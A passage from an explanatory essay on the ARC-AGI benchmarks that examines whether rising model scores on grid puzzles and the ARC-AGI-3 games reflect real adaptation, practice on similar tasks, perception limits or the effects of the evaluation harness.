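1. A model invents puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. It attempts each puzzle and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. Developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeat the cycle.

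From this practice, the model learns ways of reasoning that work on puzzles of this type, not the answers to the test. After the model has practised on millions of puzzles, a new one may be so similar to them that solving it takes little or no adaptation.

Suppose every puzzle used two different operations in a fixed order, chosen from a stock of 200 such as falling, mirroring and recolouring. There would be 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible rules, and a million practice puzzles could cover each one 25 times. A secret puzzle could still have a grid the model had never seen, but the model would have practised its rule. With three operations there would be almost 7.9 million rules, and a million puzzles could cover at most about an eighth of them. Real puzzles are less regular than this, but practice should still cover the rules of a simple test sooner than those of a complex one. Models did do well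 on ARC-AGI-1 before ARC-AGI-2, although we would expect the same order if they were just getting better at reasoning.

The foundation believes something like this has happened with both tests. Its main published evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code unprompted. But a model can learn the code from web pages about ARC, so this doesn't show that Google had it practise on generated puzzles. Knowing that 3 stands for green also hardly helps a model find a rule. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the overfitting is accidental or deliberate, or measure how much it helps.

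NVARC trained on millions of practice samples but scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2, so the amount of practice cannot fully explain how well models solve new puzzles. A larger model that reasons at length might get far more out of the same practice.

### Why secret puzzles do not settle the matter

A private test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but if the secret puzzles resemble the public ones, practising for the public puzzles also prepares the model for the secret ones. ARC's designers made each puzzle different from the others and from anything they found on the web. This worked well against systems that could only repeat what they had memorised, but it works less well against reasoning models, which, as the foundation accepts, can adapt to tasks some distance from their training data. The better a model can apply what it learned from similar puzzles, the fewer practice puzzles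 its developers need to cover the test.

ARC Prize checks for overfitting by comparing a model's scores on public and semi-private puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, it counts the two scores as being in good agreement if they are within three percentage points. Such agreement is good evidence against crude memorisation, because a model that had memorised the public puzzles would do much better on those. But a model that had practised on a million similar puzzles would do about equally well on both sets, and so would one that worked out every rule from scratch, so agreement doesn't show whether a model practised or adapted.

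The foundation concludes that testing generalization requires private puzzles that differ in kind from any public examples. This conflicts with its aim, described by Chollet and colleagues, of using the public training puzzles to expose solvers to all the Core Knowledge priors that the test requires. Making the public puzzles better preparation for an honest solver also makes them a better template for mass practice.

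### Unfamiliar symbols and freshly made puzzles

One way to estimate how much familiarity matters is to change a feature of the puzzles that should not affect their difficulty. In a preliminary experiment, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits with symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and an @ sign for 3, but kept the rules and layouts the same (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). Over two runs at medium effort on the public evaluation puzzles, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

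The researchers conclude that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to ARC's digits. That probably explains some of the drop, but models may also find rows of punctuation harder to read than rows of digits for reasons unrelated to ARC. On ARC-AGI-1, the model kept over four-fifths of its score with punctuation in place of digits. This does not rule out practice, because a model that had practised thousands of rules about falling and mirroring could still use them once it had worked out the symbols.

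New puzzles are a more direct test. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) made a set of 50 puzzles by hand, called P-ARC, and compared five models' scores on it with the same models' scores on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | New P-ARC puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 31% |
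| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 17% |

Every model scored much lower on the new P-ARC puzzles than on the public ones, but the new puzzles were harder as well as unfamiliar, so the drop can't be attributed to novelty alone. The models had an advantage on the public puzzles, since Anthropic has reported training Claude Opus 4.6 on them and other companies have probably done the same. P-ARC's makers put its difficulty somewhere between that of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, based on their own impression. They kept a puzzle if at least one colleague could solve it and did not measure how often people in general succeed. They also ran the models at low reasoning effort, and Claude, which did best, used far more tokens on P-ARC than the other models.

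Claude's 64% is impressive because these puzzles did not exist when Anthropic trained it. Yet many of them use familiar operations. Nine involve gravity, bouncing or other motion, and eight involve rotation, reflection or similar transformations. So Claude can solve new puzzles of a known kind, which we would expect whether it adapts or has practised. All five models are older than GPT-5.6, the first in OpenAI's GPT-5 series to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2. A later model's score would be harder to interpret, since P-ARC is now public and the model could have trained on its puzzles.

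*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of puzzles, generated by a program that combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. The researchers checked 1,600 of these by hand, then gave them to models whose weights anyone can download. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of test grids right. It scored 83% on finding the centre of something and 81% on extending lines to a boundary, but only 40% on putting things in order and 33% on counting.

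Each puzzle had ten test inputs instead of the usual one or two, to check whether a model had really found the rule. Every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model averaging 63.5% would get all ten right on 63.5% of puzzles if it always either found the rule and applied it perfectly or missed it entirely, but on only about 1% if each answer independently had a 63.5% chance of being right. The actual result lies between these figures, so the models evidently find many rules, but often apply them unreliably or find rules that work for only some of the inputs.

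The researchers also trained two small networks from scratch on puzzles from the same generator. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 7%, and VARC, which treats grids as images, scored 18%. Both scored far below Qwen3.5-27B, which had not trained on the generator's puzzles. So a small network can practise on the same kind of puzzle it is tested on and still do much worse than a general reasoning model. The study's scores probably understate what the best models could do by late 2026, because it left out commercial models and the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

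Scores on other tests can also reveal narrow practice. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. High scores on grid puzzles did not guarantee success in a new format, although the games also require exploration and planning, which the puzzles don't.

### Can the model read the grid?

A model can also fail a puzzle because it misreads the grid. Language models usually receive grids as text, one row after another. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one below it may be 60 tokens apart. The model therefore has to match positions across many rows to recognise a column that a person would see at once.

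*LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (anokas, December 2024) tested OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini on puzzles it could solve, enlarged by doubling every row and column. The enlarged grids have four times as many cells, but the rule is essentially the same. Of 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved at their original size, it solved only 8 when they were enlarged. Luck is unlikely to explain the drop. When o1-mini retried 57 puzzles it had solved before, it solved 39 of them (68%) again. At that rate, it would have solved about 27 of those 39 on another attempt at their original size.

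The jump in ARC scores from 5% to 87.5% with o3-preview may overstate the gain in reasoning and understate how well earlier models could reason. By anokas's count, earlier models struggled once a puzzle's example grids contained more than about 512 cells in total, while o3-preview could cope with perhaps 4,096. People's success rates did not depend on grid size. Most ARC puzzles have around 1,000 cells, so a model that became somewhat better at reading long grids would be able to handle a typical puzzle, and its score would rise sharply even if its reasoning had hardly improved.

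Beger and colleagues found that o3 scored 77.1% on ConceptARC, a set of simple grid puzzles, when it received the grids as text, but only 5.6% when it received them as images. Access to Python tools raised the image score to 29.2%, apparently because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grid. When also asked to state the rule in words, o3 with images and Python gave the intended rule for 40.0% of puzzles, so it often understood a puzzle that it then got wrong.

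Large grids are much less of an obstacle to newer models, at least when the puzzles are given as text. ARC-AGI-2 has large grids too, and GPT-6.2 solves almost all of its puzzles.

### Combining simple operations

Wu and colleagues argued in February 2025 that language models lacked fluid intelligence partly because they could not combine skills. They broke ARC's rules into six basic operations and wrote 100 puzzles for each. GPT-4o scored 98% on changing a shape's colour and 96% on filling the inside of a shape, but only 15% on copying a shape, 13% on moving one, 12% on mirroring a grid and 2% on a form of scaling. Smaller grids roughly doubled its scores for moving and copying, which again suggests that it had trouble reading the grids.

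The researchers then wrote 100 puzzles that required both moving and copying. GPT-4o did badly, but this is little evidence about its ability to combine skills, since it could rarely move or copy a shape at all. Two small open models, Mistral and Llama-3, provide better evidence. The researchers trained them on 1,500 moving puzzles and 1,500 copying puzzles. Both models improved at each operation separately but still struggled with the combination.

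Wu and colleagues concluded that such models rely on pattern recognition and memory, which is closer to crystallized intelligence. This was a reasonable description of models in 2024, but the best reasoning models have since overcome this limitation on grid puzzles. The top score on ARC-AGI-2, which deliberately includes rules that combine several operations, rose from under 3% to 95.8%. Practice with combinations could account for some of that rise, but it is harder to argue that today's models cannot combine operations at all.

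### Right answers from unintended rules

Even a correct grid can come from a rule that the puzzle's designer did not have in mind. ConceptARC helps to study this because each of its 480 test items centres on one simple idea, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". When it appeared in 2023, people scored 91% and GPT-4 scored 25%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). Two years later, Beger and colleagues found that o3 at medium effort scored 77.1% in text, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 60.2%. People scored 73% when only their first attempts counted.

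Beger and colleagues asked each model for its answer and for its rule in plain language. Members of the team then judged whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. Four of them independently judged the same 192 rules, and any two agreed 85% of the time on average. The models' grids followed their stated rules in over 90% of the cases the team checked, so the rules are a fair guide to how the models reached their answers.

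About 27% of o3's correct text answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about the same share for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Many of the unintended rules treated ARC's colour codes as quantities. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the least frequent values. This fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it would fail if someone swapped the codes for two of the colours. People's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

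The human figure of 7% is uncertain because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the figure would be 26%, close to o3's 27%. That is an extreme assumption, but the true gap could be smaller than the reported one. People also saw coloured pictures, so they could not have used the digits as clues. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might find the same shortcuts. They reply that they are challenging the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction, which does look unsafe.

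Unintended rules are weaker evidence against adaptation. Claude's rule about the second smallest value is odd, so Claude probably worked it out from the examples rather than having practised it. A solver that does this has adapted to a new puzzle, even though it used a clue that the designers did not intend. The finding therefore casts more doubt on whether the puzzles test Core Knowledge priors in models than on whether the models can find new rules.

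*PotARCin* asked newer models to use each rule in five further ways:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

On the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the right grid 89% of the time but passed all five tasks on only 58% of puzzles. The corresponding figures were 84% and 47% for GPT-5.4, and 88% and 38% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the new P-ARC puzzles, no model passed all five tasks on more than 8% of puzzles.

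Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A solver with an independent 80% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. GPT-5.4's success rates on the separate tasks multiply to 34%, so its actual 47% is higher than we would expect if its successes were independent. Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but failed another task on the public puzzles, the program was inconsistent with the model's wrong answer 79% of the time. However, we would expect a correct program to be inconsistent with a wrong answer. Each task also took place in a new conversation, so the model had to find the rule again and may have found a different one.

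The same experiments give better evidence that the models are inconsistent. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. We don't know how consistent people would be, because the researchers did not give the five tasks to a comparison group of people.

Mondorf and colleagues looked for shared ideas by comparing models' internal activations, rather than their answers, across many puzzles. The activations grouped by operation, such as moving, removing or recolouring objects. Puzzles about moving things often fell close together even when their scenes and detailed rules were very different. The designers' spatial concepts, such as "inside and outside", influenced the grouping much less. This fits Chollet's account, in which a reasoning model solves a new puzzle by recombining parts it already has. The groupings alone do not show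 whether the models acquired those parts by practising on grid puzzles or from their wider training.

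## Can models work out an unfamiliar game by playing it?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of wordless games that ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Unlike in a grid puzzle, where the solver sees all the evidence at once, players get evidence only by making moves, and they have to work out both the goal and how to reach it. The best model scored 0.5% at release, and by November another had scored 100%. Part of that rise comes from changes in the software around the models, and the scoring rule makes low scores look lower than many readers would expect.

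### The games

A small studio at the ARC Prize Foundation made 135 games by hand. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or selects a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. People see the grid as a coloured picture, while models receive it as text. In its official tests, the foundation tells each model "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", explains how to submit a move, and gives no other help.

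In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to use both to copy a target pattern in the top left of the screen. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, that the pattern is a target or that copying it completes the level.

As with the grid puzzles, the designers tried to make the games require only Core Knowledge priors. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to avoid similarities to existing video games. Each game has an informal name, but the foundation publishes only a four-character code because the name might give away the goal.

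The first level of each game is a tutorial, and random key-pressing sometimes completes it. In ls20, a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of doing so. Later levels require players to combine what they learned earlier, and the designers checked that a million random moves did not complete any of these levels.

ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one, so developers have plenty to practise on. ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and the other 55 for its contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics. Training on the public games should therefore help less than training on public grid puzzles did, although both sets of games have the same screen, controls and general kind of problem.

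### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 scores measure action efficiency: how few moves a player needs to complete an unfamiliar level, compared with a human baseline. The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed the level. For each level:

level score = (human baseline / player's moves)²

Because the ratio is squared, a player that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning between moves does not lower a model's score, however long it takes.

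Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2, needs twice as many moves on level 3 and four times as many on level 4, and never completes level 5:

| Level | Weight | Moves compared with people | Level score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Same | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Same | 1 | 2 |
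| 3 | 3 | Twice as many | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | Four times as many | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets 4 points out of 15, or 26.7%, even though it completed four of the five levels. If it had also completed level 5 at the human pace, it would have scored 60%.

An agent can earn extra credit by beating the baseline, up to a cap, but the foundation's paper is inconsistent about the cap. The text caps a level's score at 115%, while the formula caps the ratio of moves at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. A game's total cannot exceed 100% under either rule, so the discrepancy matters only when an agent is fast on some levels and slow on others. An agent that earned the maximum on levels 1 to 4 but needed twice as many moves as the human baseline on level 5 would score 85% under the rule in the text and 96.5% under the formula. Under both rules, a score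 near 100% can include levels on which the agent was slower than people.

To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as people on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a model that slow would earn at most 4% on the level. But levels come in order, so a model that runs out of moves on level 1 never reaches the others. An agent that needed six times as many moves as people to learn the controls on level 1, then matched them on every later level, would score 93.5% without the limit but zero with it.

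A score of 100% is also well above what an ordinary first-time player achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The baseline for each level includes only people who completed it, while anyone who fails the level scores zero on it.

### From 0.5% to 100%

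A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features from the model's developer.

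The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The newest pairs come from Faisal's report of results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026.

| Date of model's score | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
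| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 5's score presumably belongs in the Standard column, since ARC Prize announced only in September that it would report both conditions. ARC Prize's overall results table gives one score per model without naming the harness, and for the last four models here it gives the higher one. Its scores of 30% for Opus 5 and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra therefore probably come from different conditions. Scores with the Standard harness alone still rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months.

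### What went wrong in the early runs

ARC Prize records every move and any reasoning the model shows. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare these strategies with 160 replays, and then checked the findings by hand. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%.

The most common failure was noticing what a key did without working out how it helped to win. In the game cd82, Opus found by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the target, and it scored 0%.

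The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Breakout and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about flowing sand or flooding areas with colour, then wasted moves testing that idea. A slight visual resemblance often led the models to a complete but wrong theory of how to play, so some of their domain knowledge about games hindered them. Chollet's description of base models, "memorize, fetch, apply", fits these runs rather well, although both models could reason at length.

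Completing a level didn't always mean that a model understood it. In ka59, Opus completed level 1 in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. Level 2 required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered. In ar25, Opus correctly recognised mirrored movement on level 1 and discovered on level 2 that it could move the mirror's axis, but then it started inventing rules about punching holes.

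The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including some correct ones, but rarely committed to any. In the game ar25, it identified the mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

GPT-5.5's normal runs did not include its reasoning, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that prompted it to explain itself. Its explanations may differ from the reasoning behind its official score. The harness may also have caused some of the mistakes, because it discarded the models' private reasoning after each move. Forgetting could explain why Opus lost its correct idea about the mirror in ar25, but it does not explain well why Opus carried a wrong idea from one level to the next in ka59.

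### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact symbolic descriptions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In s5i5, a game with adjustable coloured parts, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the parts with colours 8 and 10 in a particular order. Other notes record where each control is on the screen. In another game, wa30, the note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

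Earlier models wrote similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information for their length. Astra's notes connected actions to objects and objects to a plan, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in cd82. We don't know how much the notation helped, because a model that understands a game will probably write good notes about it, and ARC Prize did not test Astra without the notation.

At its highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had predicted that models would need many more moves than people even once they could complete the games. It found that the best models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand the mechanics.

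Astra needed much less experience of each game than people did, but far more money and computation. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. It argues that most of this money paid for people's time, and estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

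Action efficiency also leaves out prior knowledge. Chollet's formula divides by both priors and experience, P + E, and the number of moves is a reasonable stand-in only for E, since each move gives the player new information. A model that had already learned thousands of puzzle games would get the same credit as one that had never seen a game if both needed equally few moves. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn a new game from very little play, but it doesn't show how much this depended on earlier knowledge.

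ARC Prize also tried Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built a separate set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes. It then added programs for handling combat, predicting how patrols would move, and comparing its predictions with what happened. This refinement loop is much like those used for grid puzzles, except that the model has to gather the examples itself. Human testers had no code or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these runs as results for the model and its tools together.

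### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6's 7.8%, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed Pokémon FireRed. When the company examined the runs, it found two faults in the official harness:

- After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time.
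- Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness removed the oldest messages. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see no more than about 42 screens.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. One kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarised long conversations instead of cutting them off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. It seems fair to count the higher score as a measure of the model, because the settings contain no information about the games and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also struggle.

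Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he thinks companies may use general-purpose settings as long as they did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize still has good reasons to keep a neutral condition, in which every model uses the same simple interface. Differences in score are then easier to attribute to the models, whereas a specialised harness can contain its designers' understanding of the games. To show an extreme case, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also argues that a future general intelligence should not need help designed for each new kind of task.

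In an early experiment, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the score stayed at 0.0% on bp35. The foundation concluded that the model had not been failing because it misread the grid, and that a harness that works on some games may not work on others. The tr87 result supports the first conclusion for that game, but the model may still have misread the grid in bp35.

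Later harnesses worked on many more games. Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% on the 25 public games, compared with 13.33% in the official test with the same weights. Claude models scored about 99%. The comparison is somewhat generous, because the team reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its AVO agent system. The models of July 2026 could evidently play these games much better than their official scores suggested.

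The harness mattered a great deal for Astra too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts its 99.9% with the 62.7% it got in ARC Prize's own software. The headline goes too far, because a comparison between OpenAI's models under similar conditions shows a large improvement in the model itself:

| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, semi-private games | 7.78% | 62.7% |
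| Reasoning kept and long conversations condensed | 38.3% (public games) | 99.9% (semi-private games) |

If anything, the second row understates the improvement, because GPT-5.6 played the easier public games. OpenAI needed both a better model and a harness that preserved the model's work to get from 7.78% to 99.9%.

Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning settings with the Provider Adapter, but only between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness. Even with the reasoning effort set to "none", the Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If the model did no private reasoning at that setting, the harness had none to discard, so the handling of earlier observations and long conversations must also affect the score.

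Astra also did not need long private reasoning before each move to reach 96.7%. It could still reason in its visible replies, and OpenAI had trained it to reason, so this was not a test of a base language model. But a model can build up its understanding over a whole game, as long as it keeps what it has already found out. In the games Astra solved under both conditions, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, presumably because it had less to work out again.

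The choice of harness changes which model scores higher. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the Standard harness but trails it slightly with the Provider Adapter. The Standard score depends partly on how well a model chooses what notes to write, which is a useful skill for long tasks. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, because human testers also kept their memories.

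### Good at grid puzzles but poor at games

Some recent models do well on ARC-AGI-2 and very badly on the games. These are all scores from ARC Prize's results table, which doesn't state the harness:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
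| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on grid puzzles but 70 points apart on games. The squared scoring exaggerates the gap but can't account for all of it. An agent that completed every level within the five-times limit on moves would score at least about 4%, so Inkling must have failed some levels.

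One possible explanation is that Inkling's developers gave it a lot of practice on grid puzzles, but the practice was too narrow to help with games. Another is that a model could be good at finding rules in a few examples but lose track of a game that lasts hundreds of moves. Inkling's score may also depend heavily on the harness. GPT-5.6 had a similar pattern of scores in July, and it did far better once its harness stopped discarding its work.

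The 2026 competition shows how far open models can get with software built for the games. Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. ARC Prize describes the company's earlier entry, "The Duck", which won a prize at the halfway stage using a small open model that played by writing and running Python. Frieder's system, which kept files of confirmed and rejected rules, scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor.

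These scores are far above those of much larger commercial models earlier in the year. They partly reflect the designers' knowledge of what the games are like, so ARC Prize Foundation would count them as weaker evidence of general adaptation. However, the designers could not give the system the rules of the hidden games. The software gave the model a method for investigating a game, such as trying a few moves and recording what they ruled out, but the model still had to work out how each game was played.

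### Could practice on similar games explain the rise?

Like grid puzzles, these games are a verifiable domain, because the game signals when a player completes a level. Developers could therefore have models practise on automatically generated games, as they could with puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation anticipated this and listed it among the kinds of overfitting that its official scores should avoid.

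The timing fits this explanation. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness less than two months later. By then the format had been public for about half a year. If only some companies practiced, that would also help explain why models with similar ARC-AGI-2 scores differ so much on the games.

The private games offer some protection against prior practice because they share few mechanics with the public ones. But the foundation could not compare them with practice games that companies generated privately. If those practice games included enough mazes, mirrors, moving patrols and adjustable parts, a private game might mostly rearrange familiar mechanics. Comparing public and private scores doesn't show whether this happened, because the private games are harder. GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.78% on the private ones, but we would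 expect a drop even if it had never practised.

Practice might also teach a model particular mechanics, such as how mirrored movement works, which it can recognise later. Or it might teach the model to investigate any game by pressing each key, noting what changes, guessing the goal, and abandoning the guess if it fails. Recognising a mechanic reduces the need to adapt, whereas knowing how to investigate makes the model better at adapting. Varied practice taught the small regression models described earlier to handle new problems from the same family. Varied practice on games could similarly help a model with new puzzle games without making it much better at an unfamiliar job.

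The harness experiments are the best evidence that practice on lookalike games does not explain everything. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% when the foundation tested it at the games' release in March, but with the Duke harness it nearly reached the maximum on one game. By July, GPT-5.6 could score over 95% on the public games with a harness that helped it write down and test rules, although its official score was still 7.78%. If the models could already find rules, better memory and organisation could have produced much of the later rise in scores.

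That argument is weaker for the private games, because the large gains from outside harnesses in July were on public games that GPT-5.6 might have seen in training. Practice probably contributed to the rise, but we can't tell how much without access to the training data.

### Other games

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 has completed the commercial game Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone, won at Slay the Spire, and solved the first stages of the puzzle game Baba Is You. These are impressive feats of long-term play, but people have written a great deal about all three games, so success at them is weak evidence of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar one.

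Slay the Spire 2 is a better test because it came out after GPT-5.6's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Ethan Mollick showed the model beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges while running in Codex. The model couldn't have learned the sequel's new features from guides in its training data, but it could have read about the first game, which is very similar. The cards in both games also have their effects written on them. We can't tell from one win how often the model succeeds.

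This fits the ARC Prize Foundation's view that reasoning models can adapt when they know the domain well. Unlike Slay the Spire 2, the ARC-AGI-3 games have no written rules or famous predecessor, so the player has to discover more. They are simpler in one respect, because the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas a Slay the Spire 2 player has to plan around random card draws.

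## What happens when familiar knowledge is removed or contradicted?

People outside an AI company can rarely tell how new a puzzle or game is to the company's model. Researchers can instead compare how the model does on two versions of a task that require the same reasoning, where stored knowledge helps much more with one version. If the model does well on the familiar version and badly on the altered one, the size of the drop suggests how much it relied on what it already knew.

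### Addition in base 9

The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9. In base 10, 7 + 5 makes twelve, so we write 2 and carry 1. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten. Twelve is one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1. The procedure is otherwise the same. A model that has learned how carrying works should manage both sums, but one that relies on remembered sums will tend to answer 62 even in base 9, because ordinary text contains far more base-10 arithmetic.

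Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 such pairs of tasks for *Reasoning or Reciting?* and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on them. One altered task used a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In others, the knights and bishops swapped places at the start of a chess game, a guitar had a different tuning, or the model had to reason from premises that contradict common sense, which people also find harder. The models beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary ones. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on "narrow, non-transferable procedures". *SynthWorlds* extends the method to facts by using two collections of text with the same structure, one about the real world and one about an invented world in which a model's stored facts are meaningless.

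A model might also fail because it ignored the instruction to use base 9. To check for this, the researchers asked easier questions, such as which number follows 28 in base 9. The answer is 30, since base 9 has no digit 9. If a model answers this correctly but still gets 27 + 35 wrong, it has interpreted the instruction correctly but can't reliably carry it out.

Even then, a drop can have causes other than lost knowledge:

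- The altered task may need more steps or a longer answer.
- The altered text may be harder for the model to read, for instance because unusual words split into awkward tokens.
- The model may know the general method but have little practice at this version. Most people who understand base 9 would still add more slowly in it and make more mistakes.

Testing people on the same two versions helps with the first problem, because the drop in their performance shows how much harder the altered task is in itself. Giving models extra time helps with the third. If a model's drop mostly disappears when it reasons for longer, it probably knew the method but lacked practice. None of the models tested in 2023 was a large reasoning model, so the test with extra time could only be done later.

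### Language puzzles in disguise

In a linguistics olympiad, school pupils work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few sentences and their translations. A model may already know the language, so *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) alters 82 puzzles from the UK competition by swapping letters, which makes the words unrecognisable but preserves the grammar.

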